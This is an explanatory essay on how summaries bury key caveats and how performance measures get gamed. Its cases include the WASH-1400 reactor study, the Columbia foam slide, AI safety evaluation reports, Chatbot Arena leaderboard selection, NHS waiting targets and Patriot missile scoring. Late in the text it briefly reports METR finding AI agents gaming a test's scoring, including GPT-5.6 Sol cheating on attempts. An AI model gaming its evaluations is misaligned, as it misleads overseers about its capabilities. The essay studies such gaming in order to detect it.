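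The charts counted only people who would die soon after an accident. This was fair because, as a footnote explained, the team had no figures for the long-term effects of fires or explosions and wanted to compare like with like. But radiation also causes cancer years later, and the estimates of those cancers were in a table eight pages after the charts. For an accident with a chance of one in a million per reactor per year, the table gave 170 extra cancers a year, mostly over a few decades. Thirty years at that rate would mean about 5,000 cancers.

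The study put the chance of ten or more early deaths at one in three million, so at the same level of probability it predicted fewer than ten. The charts started at ten deaths and therefore did not show accidents of that likelihood. The study noted that the 170 cancers would be hard to detect among the 17,000 that the exposed population would have each year without the accident. This is true, but the accident would still have caused 5,000 people to develop cancer.

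The summary also left out some of the uncertainty. According to notes under the charts, the nuclear probabilities could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction. But the table of individual risks gave a person's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident as one in five billion, with no range.

### The regulator withdraws the summary

Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee responsible for nuclear energy, wrote to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission with misgivings about the study, particularly its summary. In 1977 the commission appointed a seven-member review group, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, that included past critics and defenders of the study.

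Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether Rasmussen's team had estimated the chance of a core melting too high or too low. They were sure, however, that the estimate's error bounds were "greatly understated", because the data were thin, the statistics were poor and shared causes of failure were hard to quantify. They also found the calculations very hard to follow and called the summary "a poor description" of the study. Lewis repeated on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that the group had no reason to believe the team had overstated or understated the risk itself.

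The electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, disputed the numbers in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety*, which argues that the study's results were at most too optimistic by a factor of less than four, and were probably pessimistic. The comparison in the charts would also have held despite a large error. If reactor accidents were 100 times likelier than the study estimated, they would still have been 100 times less likely than other accidents to kill large numbers of people quickly. An error that large would have mattered much more to the commission's engineers, who might have wanted to use the estimates to decide whether a particular plant was safe enough.

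The commission, whose 1975 press release had called the study "a soundly based and impressive work", accepted the criticism. In January 1979 its chairman, Joseph Hendrie, sent Congress a policy statement (Hendrie, 1979) in which the commission withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement of the Executive Summary" and said it did not regard the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable.

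The commission kept event trees and fault trees, which Lewis's group had found sound. One member of the group, Frank von Hippel, doubted that these methods could show with much confidence that a core melt was far less likely than experience had already shown. The commission told its staff to use the diagrams more widely, especially to compare one type of accident with another, but to state the wide uncertainty whenever they compared reactors with other risks. It also ordered that anyone given the summary in future must be given the Lewis report with it.

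Ten weeks later, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A routine fault led to a small loss of cooling water through a stuck valve, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. WASH-1400 had identified routine faults, small losses of coolant and human error as important sources of risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the regulator was paying too little attention to them. The study's most useful warning was therefore in its body, but the public argument was mostly about the totals in its summary. In 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a draft study of five plants, updating and extending the method.

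### The last line of a slide

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the shuttle's left wing. Engineers noticed the strike on film the next day, according to a log entry reproduced by Spaceflight Now. During Columbia's 16 days in orbit, a team that included Boeing engineers tried to estimate the damage. On 1 February the shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth, and all seven people on board died.

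The team used an equation called Crater to estimate how deep debris would cut into the shuttle's heat-shielding tiles. Crater predicted a cut deeper than the tiles were thick. The engineers discounted this, partly because Crater had usually overestimated the damage in tests with small pieces of foam. They presented their results to managers on 24 January, and one slide was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". "Conservatism" meant that the equation tended to overestimate damage, but a manager could easily take it to mean that the shuttle was safe.

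Two lines in smaller type at the bottom of the slide undermined the title. According to one, the flight condition was "significantly outside of test database". The other gave the volumes of the foam ramp on the tank, 1,920 cubic inches (about the size of a cabin suitcase), and of the test pieces, 3 cubic inches (about the size of an egg). The ramp was 640 times as large, so good results with the small pieces were very weak evidence about this strike.

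Edward Tufte counted eleven phrases on six levels of headings and bullet points in the slide, and the accident board printed his analysis. The comparison of volumes was on one of the lowest levels. The slide also used "significant" or "significantly" five times, for anything from a measurable difference to damage that could destroy the shuttle. The board wrote that a senior manager might read the slide and "not realize that it addresses a life-threatening situation". In his post *Columbia Accident Investigation Board*, Tufte (2003) drew attention to the board's wider complaint that NASA officials kept giving it slides instead of technical reports.

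The result became even simpler after the meeting. The Washington Times (2003) quoted an engineering assessment in which the expected outcome was "possible localized structural damage, but no burn-through and no safety of flight issue". Readers could not learn about the egg and the suitcase from that sentence.

A better slide might not have saved the crew. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers had already refused the team's request for photographs of the wing, and that over the years they had come to treat lost foam as a maintenance problem. The board also thought NASA had reversed the burden of proof, as it had before the Challenger launch. The slide was about tiles, but the fatal hole was in a carbon panel on the front edge of the wing. The board's investigators later fired foam at a real panel and made a hole about 16 inches (40 cm) across.

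The engineers put their most reassuring finding in the title and the reason to doubt it in the last line. A typed memo laid out the same way would have hidden the problem just as well, so it makes little sense to blame PowerPoint either. If the title had been "Foam is 640 times larger than anything we tested", the managers would at least have had to explain why they were not worried.

### What AI reports leave out

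Readers of AI safety reports face the same difficulty, because the reports often omit details that would help readers judge a result. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025, some by AI developers and some by outside testers. They gave each report 0, 1 or 2 points for how fully it covered nine topics. The average was 0.86, but the points are ranks, so the counts are easier to interpret.

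| Topic | Reports that covered it at least minimally |
|---|---|
| What the testers evaluated | 20 of 20 |
| Limitations | 18 of 20 |
| Assumptions | 12 of 20 |
| What access and resources the testers had | 7 of 20 |
| How the testers were chosen and paid, and any conflicts of interest | 3 of 20 |
| When the results would be out of date | 0 of 20 |

All three reports in the fifth row came from developers, and even these mostly described arrangements for the people whose test results were compared with the model's. None of the outside testers' reports scored above zero on this topic, although independence is the main reason to use an outside tester. The survey measured only what the reports disclosed, so a careful team that disclosed little could score badly, while a team that admitted it had no outside review and explained why could get full marks for that topic.

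Staufer and colleagues also interviewed ten experts, who said that policymakers have little time and tend to read these reports for the main points. This makes the summary more important, because a policymaker is unlikely to find a qualification on page 90.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three of the most detailed reports of spring 2025 with STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. On each report's best-documented test, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 at least partly met 11 of the 23 applicable criteria, OpenAI's on o3 met 11 of 20, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro met 5 of 19. The companies could have improved by copying one another, since 16 of the 23 criteria were at least partly met by one or more of them. None of the reports gave an example question, a full account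 of how the testers got the best performance from the model, or the results that would have changed the conclusion.

Some of these omissions change what a score means. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models on six tests, so readers could see a modest improvement. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, which showed that Gemini beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the others. One expert score came from a harder version of the test, which made the model look better by comparison, but readers still need expert scores to judge whether the model could replace an expert.

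In OpenAI's report, o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test with a single correct answer to each question. When the test's makers used their recommended version, which requires selecting every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The single-answer version had probably become too easy to reveal the improvement.

Reed and colleagues looked at only three reports and thought reporting was improving overall. *Evaluation Cards*, from June 2026, covers 101,843 results for 5,816 models and still describes systematic gaps. Its developers say readers can't reliably trace a summary claim to the evidence behind it.

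### Results without an argument

Some critics make the stronger complaint that most of these reports would not support the companies' safety claims even if every result in them were right. In OpenAI's o3 report, for example, the model did so well on one biology test that OpenAI said the test was reaching saturation, and it matched or beat the experts on three others. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to make known biological threats, which kept o3 just below the High risk level. It did not explain why these scores fell short of that level or what scores would have reached it.

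The critics also think the companies underestimate their models by not trying hard enough to get good results. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, with one attempt at each task. When it allowed several attempts, the score rose to about 0.72.

One reply is that the tests exaggerate the danger. Most tasks are short and self-contained, and the model does not have to remember what happened last week or learn from a failed experiment, as someone making a weapon would. On this view, a company can reasonably set a very high threshold for treating a test score as alarming. This may well be right about o3, but the criticism of the report still stands because OpenAI didn't make that argument in it. Another reply is that somebody has to define a good evaluation before anyone can say that a company's tests fall short. STREAM partly does this for reporting,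 though it doesn't define how much risk is acceptable.

Companies have good reasons to withhold some details of biological tests. Reed and colleagues suggest that an independent expert could check these details and publicly confirm them. A company can explain what result would change its mind without helping an attacker much, so secrecy is a weak excuse for leaving that out. In July 2025, three months after the o3 report, OpenAI took the precaution of treating its ChatGPT agent as High in biology. "On the cusp" was therefore probably an honest description, but nobody outside OpenAI could have used the published scores to predict when the level would change.

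### A grade for the whole company

The Future of Life Institute condenses its findings even further in its AI Safety Index, giving each company one overall letter grade. For the July 2025 edition, its staff used public documents and a questionnaire to collect evidence on 33 indicators for seven companies. A panel of outside experts used the evidence to grade each company in six areas. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged them. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+.

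| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C | C− |
| Current harms | B− | B | C+ |
| Safety frameworks | C | C | D+ |
| Existential safety | D | F | D− |
| Governance and accountability | A− | C− | D |
| Information sharing | A− | B | B |
| Overall | C+ | C | C− |

All three companies got their worst grades for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI much more capable than today's. An average lets good grades in other areas make up for these. If the institute had graded each company by its worst area, as OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework rated a model by its worst risk category, Anthropic would have got a D. Neither rule is wrong in itself, but being good at sharing information doesn't make up for losing control of a dangerous system.

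The average also doesn't show why Anthropic is ahead. Based on the printed letter grades, nearly three quarters of its lead over OpenAI comes from governance and information sharing, so the gap is much smaller in how well the companies test and control their models. The experts' grades depend partly on what companies choose to disclose, so a company that does good work but keeps it private may get a lower grade than it deserves.

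The letter grades measure a company's safety practices, not how much danger it creates. A company with no safety plan may get an F even though its models are too weak to pose much risk of catastrophe, and the company building the most dangerous system in the world may get a C+. The institute that chose the indicators and the panel also campaigns for limits on AI. But it publishes the evidence and the grades for each area, so readers who disagree with the weights can work out a different result. The overall grade is most useful as a starting point for reading the grades for each area.

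### What a summary has to keep

A summary cannot include everything, and if it tried, the managers would stop reading it. The writer can decide what to keep by asking whether leaving something out could change the reader's decision. The cancers pass this test, as do the 640-fold difference in size and the experts' scores, and each would have taken one sentence. A good summary should therefore include:

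- the result as a number, with its range and the limit it must meet
- what the number leaves out
- the biggest difference between the tests and real use
- the best evidence against the conclusion, in the same size of type as the conclusion
- any disagreement among the people who did the work
- what result would change the conclusion, and where to find the evidence.

The coupling engineers can fit all of this into a short paragraph for their managers:

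"One of 80 couplings failed, and two more leaked slightly. All three leaked in the cold and came from the same batch. The true failure rate could be from almost zero to nearly 7%, so we have not shown that it is below our 2% limit. We tested the couplings lying still in a dry freezer. The fitters say the couplings are hard to close with gloves on, which we have not tested. We recommend shipping to warm regions only, until further cold tests put the whole range of possible failure rates below 2%. The results for each coupling are attached."

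## How measures are gamed and how it shows

The coupling company will probably test a new model the same way next year. By then its designers will know that a leak counts only above a set flow and that the limit is 2%. If their bonus depends on meeting the limit, they will have at least four ways to do so without making the coupling safer at a filling station.

| Practice | What the designers could do | Trace it leaves |
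|---|---|---|
| Improving only what is measured | Design a joint that seals well when it lies still but is even harder to close with gloves on | The leak rate falls while fitters' complaints rise |
| Selecting which results to report | Test five batches and report the best | Couplings go to the test laboratory and have no result |
| Changing the model or definition | Raise the flow at which a leak counts | The definition changes shortly before a good result |
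| Shading scores near a threshold | Write down a flow just above the limit as just below it | Many readings lie just inside the limit and few just outside |

Reporting only the best batch can mislead readers without any false measurement. If the true failure rate is 5%, a batch of 20 has a 36% chance of showing no failures, and the chance that at least one of five such batches shows none is 89%. Every trace in the table can also have an innocent cause, so an outsider who treats each one as proof of gaming will accuse many honest people.

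### Law schools and their rank

Reactivity is the change in people's behaviour that comes from being measured. The standard study of it, *Rankings and Reactivity* (Espeland and Sauder, 2007), examines how American law schools responded to the annual rankings in *U.S. News & World Report*.

Part of the effect is a self-fulfilling prophecy. At the time of the study, 40% of a school's score came from surveys that asked academics, lawyers and judges about its reputation. Few of these people knew much about nearly 200 schools, so many had little to base their answers on except last year's rank. The rest of the effect comes from commensuration, because a single list turns small differences in score into differences in rank that applicants and university presidents notice.

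Law schools sent glossy brochures to the people who filled in the surveys, and moved scholarship money from poorer applicants to those with high test scores. Some admitted weaker applicants as part-time students, whose test scores did not count in the rankings until U.S. News changed the rule. Others gave their unemployed graduates temporary jobs when it was time to count how many were employed. U.S. News and the American Bar Association later tightened the employment rules so that a job in a beauty salon no longer counted the same as one in a law firm. Sauder said in an interview carried by GSRA (2016) that schools found ways to game each improved measure.

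Gaming is a form of reactivity that raises the score without serving the measure's purpose, or that serves the purpose at the expense of something nobody scores. A school that expands its careers office because the rankings count jobs is also reacting to being measured, but this isn't gaming, because its students are better off.

### What Goodhart and Campbell said

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, stated what is now called Goodhart's law in 1975, while writing about monetary policy. He said that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Suppose a central bank notices that spending rises and falls with the amount of money in certain accounts. If it restricts those accounts to curb spending, banks and customers can move to other kinds of account. The official money supply then falls but spending does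 not, even though nobody has reported a false figure.

The popular version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is a later paraphrase by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. It is much broader than Goodhart's own remark, which was about statistical relationships.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on evaluating social programmes, stated what is called Campbell's law in 1976. He argued that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. One of his examples was President Nixon's campaign against crime. Police could lower the crime rate by recording fewer offences or putting them in less serious categories. In Washington, where a theft of $50 or more counted as a serious crime, researchers found that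 officers had been valuing stolen goods at just under $50.

Both laws describe only tendencies, so evaluators have to find out case by case how large the distortion is and whether it outweighs the good that a target does.

### Shorter waits in English hospitals

In 2001 the British government began publishing star ratings for health service organisations in England. Each rating summarised about 50 kinds of target, a few "key" ones mattered most, and managers whose organisations did badly could lose their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, called this regime "targets and terror".

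Reported waiting times fell sharply. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in accident and emergency (A&E) departments dropped from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004. By March 2003, almost nobody in England had been waiting more than 12 months for a planned hospital admission. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which did not use star ratings, 10%, 16% and 22% had been waiting that long. LSE's account of work by its own professor Gwyn Bevan quotes the writer Nicholas Timmins, who had "no doubt" that targets and terror worked.

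In 2004–05, official figures showed that 96% of A&E patients were seen within four hours, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they had been, up from 69% two years earlier. The share of patients waiting longer than four hours therefore fell by about eight percentage points according to patients and by about 18 according to the health service, though the periods do not match exactly. Since patients also reported fewer long waits, some of the improvement was probably real.

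The gap may have innocent explanations, since patients may misjudge how long they waited and many hospitals had old computer systems that recorded times badly. But some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. An investigator could check for this by comparing the ambulance's arrival time with the time the hospital started its clock. Running the same survey in Wales would also have helped, because if patients tend to exaggerate their waits, Welsh patients should have done so too.

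The worst harm occurred in care that had no target. According to a parliamentary committee cited by Bevan and Hood, one large hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments. Its incident records showed that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. Even an accurate figure for new patients' waiting times would not have revealed this harm.

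A decline in unmeasured work may have causes other than the target. Follow-up appointments, for example, might fall behind because a surgeon has left or more people need treatment. The target is more likely to be the cause if the decline began when the target was introduced, staff and money moved from the neglected work to the measured work, and similar hospitals without the target did not decline in the same way.

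### The best of 27 models

On Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing AI models, a user asks a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores. Apart from ties, the chance that a model with score a beats one with score b is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. The ranking is reliable only if each score on the site is a fair sample of how people judge that model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site had let some developers test several versions in private and publish only the best score. It counted 27 private versions from Meta between January and March 2025, shortly before the company released its Llama 4 models. It counted ten from Google and none from academic laboratories.

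Choosing the highest of several scores selects for luck as well as quality. In one test, researchers secretly submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so a 17-point gap could easily arise by chance. A lead of that size means winning only 52% of the time. If a developer submitted 27 identical copies with the same margin of error, the highest score would on average be roughly 20 points too high.

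Meta's versions were presumably not identical, and testing different ones can produce a larger gain. The researchers submitted two versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. The paper's simulations are less clear about the typical advantage, which is about 100 points from ten versions in the summary but about 50 points from 20 versions in the main text.

Developers have good reasons to test in private. They often have several candidates for release and want to know which one users prefer, without announcing an unfinished product. The site's organisers said that each developer could decide how many versions to submit, and that submitting more was not unfair to the others. If the winning version is better, users benefit. Fresh votes would show how much of its lead was luck, because a lucky version's score would tend to fall back towards the others.

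Missing trials are harder to find than a gap between two published figures. Singh and colleagues collected thousands of anonymous contests and used the models' answers about their own identity to work out who had made each model. Many of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the site and had complained to the organisers, so they were not neutral. But anyone can check the argument about choosing the best score without trusting their motives.

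In the same study, the researchers replaced some of a model's ordinary training examples with data from the Arena, up to 70% of the total. The model's win rate on a test drawn from Arena questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Training on real users' questions is a sensible way to please those users, but the higher win rate does not show a general improvement.

### A new model at JPMorgan

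In early 2012 an investment unit at JPMorgan Chase held a very large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the risk that companies fail to pay their debts. The bank limited the unit's risk using a measure called value-at-risk, or VaR. A daily VaR of $100 million at the 95% level means, according to the model, losses should exceed $100 million on only one trading day in 20.

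The unit went over its limit in January. At the end of that month the bank adopted a new model, and the unit's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, according to a US Senate investigation published the next year. In April the bank published an average VaR of $67 million for the unit's first quarter. In May, after returning to the old model, it corrected this to $129 million. The portfolio eventually lost more than $6 billion.

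Demos, an American policy group, believes that the bank changed the model to switch off the warnings. GlobalCapital's *VaR Model Errors Masked Derivatives Losses, Says JPMorgan* reports that the bank's own inquiry instead blamed operational errors. One of these errors was in a spreadsheet that measured how much certain rates had changed. It divided each change by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rises from 2% to 3%, the change of one percentage point is 40% of the average (2.5%) but only 20% of the sum (5%). The mistake halved the measured change and made the market look calmer than it was.

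That convincingly explains how the figure fell, but the mistake may have gone unnoticed because it benefited the unit, even if nobody made it deliberately. The inquiry also found that the model's developer reported to a trader who thought the old model was too cautious. People tend to look harder for errors in a result they dislike, and a lower VaR was welcome.

Banks have honest reasons to replace a risk model, and work on this one had started before January, so the date alone is weak evidence of gaming. A better test, which Demos describes as best practice, is to run both models side by side for several months. If one model gives half the VaR for the same positions, someone has to explain the difference before anyone relies on the lower figure. If the limit stays the same when the measured risk halves, traders can take twice as much risk without breaking it. Jamie Dimon, the bank's chief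 executive, told senators that the new measure "did effectively increase the amount of risk this unit was able to take", according to Treasury & Risk (2012).

An easy way to game a measure is to change a definition. Patients who needed emergency admission had to be in a bed within 12 hours, and inspectors found that one hospital had met this target by putting trolleys in hallways and counting them as beds. Ambulance services decided for themselves which calls were life-threatening, and the share they put in that category ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Differences in how ill people were can't easily explain that range.

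### Scores just inside the A grade

New York City began to post letter grades in restaurant windows in 2010. Inspectors add up points for violations, and a total of 0 to 13 earns an A, while 14 to 27 earns a B. The law professor Daniel Ho found in *Fudging the Nudge* (2012) that far more scores fell just inside the A range than just outside it. Inspectors probably overlooked small violations when a restaurant was about to miss an A. A restaurant that misses an A gets another inspection before the city posts its grade, so leniency also avoids extra work and an argument.

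One innocent explanation is that the scoring system produces some totals more often than others. The minimum is two points for a general violation, five for a critical one and seven for a public health hazard. Two combinations of these minimums add up to 13, and four add up to 14. Inspectors can give more than the minimum, so this count is not conclusive, but it gives no reason to expect a shortage of 14s. Comparing the scores with those from before 2010, when a restaurant could not lose an A by scoring 14, would be a stronger test.

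Another possibility is that the threshold really did lead people to do better. Waiting times in English A&E departments had a modest peak at four hours, which hard-working staff could produce by giving priority to patients who had waited nearly that long. English ambulances were supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes, and some services had a sharp spike in arrival times at eight minutes followed by a sudden drop. Crews could drive faster, but they couldn't easily make so many journeys end just before the eighth minute. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their times to bring them under eight minutes.

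Even so, a correction can be legitimate, because the rules did not make clear when timing should start. Checking a correction would require comparing the recorded times with a source the service could not edit, such as the telephone system or a vehicle tracker.

The coupling company can use a simple version of this check. Suppose 50 of its flow readings lie very close to the limit. If nobody has tried to stay below the limit, about half the readings should fall on each side, and 40 or more would fall below it by chance only about once in 84,000 times. But the readings may be correct, because the designers may have deliberately made couplings that leak just less than the limit. To find out, the company can ask an operator who doesn't know the limit to measure the same couplings again. Software vulnerability scores would be worth checking for the same pattern where a company's deadline for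 fixing a flaw depends on its severity level.

### The price of making gaming harder

AI systems can themselves try to game the scoring, as METR concluded in its August 2026 investigation of how OpenAI's agents behaved during a test. Remedies therefore have to work even when nobody at the company wants to cheat.

Keeping part of a test secret makes it harder to prepare only for what will be scored. Bevan and Hood compare this to speed cameras, where drivers may know where the cameras are but not which ones are switched on. Their extreme example of why secrecy matters is Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients. Historical records show that a statistical check on deaths could have identified him in 1988. But if he had known how many deaths would trigger an investigation, he could probably have stayed below that number. The check would also have put many innocent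 doctors under suspicion of murder.

Outsiders cannot challenge a bad test or an unfair threshold if it is kept secret. A company can reduce this problem by giving its rule to an independent body before testing and publishing it afterwards. Secret questions may not stay secret, because a developer that runs its AI model on its own computers receives every question the tester sends. On Chatbot Arena, such developers could collect all the questions put to their models.

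Using several measures makes it harder to neglect everything outside a single target. But the star ratings used about 50 kinds of measure, and hospitals still found unmeasured work to neglect. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that neither a few good measures nor many poor ones can remove the incentive to distort. Every extra measure takes staff time, and combining them all into one rating creates a single target again. Keeping a few measures with no reward or punishment attached may be more useful. The survey of A&E patients was informative partly because the hospitals did not supply the answers.

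Audits can reveal altered records and missing trials. In 2002, auditors spot-checked waiting lists at 41 English health service organisations and found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. Audits are expensive, and an auditor who also benefits from good results may not look very hard. Bevan and Hood suspected the British government of this, since ministers wanted to announce shorter waits. In AI testing, METR could calculate three different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol only because it had identified the attempts in which the model cheated.

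For Chatbot Arena, Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score, including those of private versions, and limiting each developer to perhaps three versions at a time. With every score published, anyone could see how many versions a developer tested to get its best result. Developers would lose some secrecy about unfinished products, and might test less as a result.

Random checks are cheaper than full audits and work well against repeated cheating. If an auditor checks 5% of records at random and a manager has falsified 60, the chance of missing all of them is just under 5%, but if the manager has falsified only one, the chance is 95%. Random checks therefore work well for protecting waiting lists but poorly for protecting a single decision about a launch or the release of an AI model. A visit can also reveal what records don't, because staff often tell inspectors what worries them.

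The coupling company could ask an outside engineer to take a few couplings at random from each shipment and test them at a filling station in winter, wearing gloves and tugging on the hose. This would cost money and delay some deliveries. The company should not base anyone's bonus on the results, because the designers would soon try to find out which filling station the engineer uses and design the couplings to do well there.

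## Contesting a published rating

The engineer with the gloves tests couplings because the company asked for it. The company has not asked the owner of a filling station in the far north, who has just received couplings rated "acceptable", but she can still challenge the rating at five points. These points differ in how much she has to see, how much she has to know, and how much depends on her standing, meaning a position that makes other people answer her.

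| Point | Her challenge | Access | Skill | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Three couplings leaked, not one | The record for each coupling, or couplings of her own to test | Enough to run or check a test | A lot, because the company can refuse to share its records |
| Scoring rule | A slight leak should count | The written rule | Enough to propose a better rule | Some |
| Comparator | The old model's 5% may come from harsher tests | The old report | Enough to see whether the two tests match | Little |
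| Threshold | 2% is too high for a fuel hose | The limit and the reason for it | Little, since the limit depends on how bad a leak would be | A lot, because only the company or a regulator can change it |
| Inference to the verdict | A rate pooled over heat and cold is a poor guide to January here | The published report | Careful reading | Little to make the point, more to get an answer |

Epoch AI used published documents to challenge Anthropic's biology tests, mainly at the last point, but it could do no more than publish its criticism. Harold Lewis's review of the reactor study had more effect because the nuclear regulator had asked for it.

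### What counted as stopping a Scud

During the Gulf War of 1991, about 80 Iraqi Scud missiles came down in or near Israel and Saudi Arabia. Crews fired American Patriot missiles at about 44 of them, the first combat use of a defence against ballistic missiles. A Patriot explodes near its target rather than on it, and destroys itself if it finds no target, so a miss could look much like a hit. Television viewers saw explosions in the night sky and took them for hits.

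*Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reports that the US Army put Patriot's success rate at 96% in March 1991, 69% that May and 59% in April 1992. The House Committee on Governmental Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile System* gives a slightly different series, which starts at 100% during the war and ends at 52%, perhaps because the last figure leaves out warheads that Patriots had only diverted.

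The meaning of "success" changed along with the figures. In February 1991 President George H. W. Bush told workers at Raytheon, which makes the Patriot, that the missile had intercepted 41 of 42 Scuds. An Army general later told Congress that "intercepted" meant only that the two missiles had crossed paths. A review for Congress, *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness* (Hildreth, 1992), quotes the definitions the Army was using by early 1992. The Army counted as a success either a "warhead kill", meaning that the Patriot had destroyed the warhead or turned it into a dud, or a "mission kill", meaning that it had diverted the Scud, with no significant damage in the defended area.

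Collins and Pinch (2002) discuss this shifting meaning in *A clean kill?*, beginning with the politics of the war. The United States needed Arab states to fight beside it against Iraq, and the alliance might have broken up if Israel had joined in. By that standard, Patriot missiles that missed every Scud could still have been a success if their presence helped to keep Israel out.

That is a legitimate meaning of "success", but it is not evidence that the missile could hit anything. Hildreth found that belief in a highly effective Patriot helped to justify more money for missile defence, including plans to defend the United States. Mitchell (2000), in *Placebo Defense*, accuses Pentagon officials of strategic deception. The House committee, however, thought that the president and the commanding general had probably not known that the claims were false.

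### How the Army scored a hit

The Army had very little raw data. Patriot units did not routinely record their radar data, apparently because people feared that recorders would make the system malfunction. To get a printout, an operator had to press a button while Scuds were arriving. The system could also report a "probable kill" when a Patriot exploded at up to six times the distance at which it was likely to destroy a warhead.

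The Army therefore relied heavily on damage on the ground. *Operation Desert Storm* (Davis, 1992), testimony to Congress from its auditor, GAO, described how the Army had collected this evidence in Saudi Arabia. One engineer worked there for 24 days in all and covered about a third of the engagements. He reached the sites days or weeks after the impacts, when people had often filled in the craters. His draft report counted a warhead as destroyed in the air if nobody had found damage from it, even though some units had not looked. A photograph supposedly of a disabled warhead actually showed a fuel tank.

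The Army's other main source was a spreadsheet compiled from telephone calls. In some of the supporting records, Patriot operators reported destroying more warheads than the number of missiles Iraq had launched. The officer responsible told GAO that he had made the spreadsheet to keep up with events, not to analyze performance. Others later used it as evidence of how well Patriot had performed.

Hildreth objected that the Army's scoring did not allow for uncertainty, and proposed adding the categories "probable kill", "probable miss" and "unknown". The Army had already begun a new study, which classified two engagements as unknown and graded its confidence in the others. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (September 1992) examined the engagements in which the Army was most confident of a kill. It found strong evidence, such as Patriot fragments in a recovered Scud, for about 9% of all engagements.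 For another 16%, it found only weaker evidence, such as radar data showing that a Patriot had come close to the Scud.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 59%, or about 26 of 44 | Warheads that the Army thought Patriots had destroyed, disabled, diverted or weakened |
| 50%, or about 22 of 44 | The same, without those diverted or weakened |
| 25%, or about 11 of 44 | Warheads that the Army was highly confident Patriots had destroyed or disabled |
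| 9%, or about 4 of 44 | Engagements for which GAO found strong evidence of a kill |

All four figures describe the same war, and dividing by the number of missiles fired gives a lower figure still. Crews fired 158 Patriots, many of them at debris or false targets, so even 26 successes would be only about one for every six missiles. The deputy manager of the Patriot project thought the number of missiles fired was irrelevant to effectiveness. GAO disagreed, which was sensible because a battery can run out of missiles.

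### Measuring misses on television film

Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had no access to the Army's classified scores. He first compared Israel before and after the Patriots arrived and found more damage afterwards. The difference was not statistically significant, but it was hard to reconcile with a 96% success rate. He and his colleague George Lewis then turned to film shot by television crews.

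Lewis and Postol (1993) acknowledged that the cameras moved and recorded only two dimensions. They got round this by using the Scud's own movement as a ruler. A video camera takes 30 pictures a second, so a Scud travelling at 2,000 metres a second moves about 67 metres between pictures. Suppose that, in the first picture of a Patriot's explosion, the gap between the Scud and the centre of the fireball is N times as long as the Scud's movement from one picture to the next. If the missiles meet almost head-on, then

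miss distance ≥ (N − 1) × v / 30

where v is the Scud's speed in metres a second. They subtract 1 because the Patriot may have exploded at any moment since the previous picture. Lewis and Postol called an attempt a clear miss only if N was at least 3, which at this speed means a miss of at least 133 metres. A Patriot's fragments were likely to destroy a warhead only within 5 to 10 metres.

They classed 24 of 32 attempts as clear misses. In the other eight, the fireball covered the Scud, so they looked for signs of what happened next, such as a flash on the ground. Altogether they scored 29 engagements, up to two of which may be duplicates. They counted 28 failures and left one undecided because the Scud may have landed outside the defended area.

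The Army's 59% success rate implies only 18 failures in all 44 engagements. Readers can therefore tell, without secret data, that the two counts cannot both be right, even if every engagement without usable film was a success.

The Army and Raytheon argued that nobody could judge interceptions from such film. GAO (1992) quoted experts who agreed, but did no technical analysis of its own. Sullivan and his co-authors, who had served on a panel of the American Physical Society, examined the method in detail and found most of the objections unconvincing. They did not make their own measurements from the films, and one member had reservations about whether the bright object in them was always the warhead.

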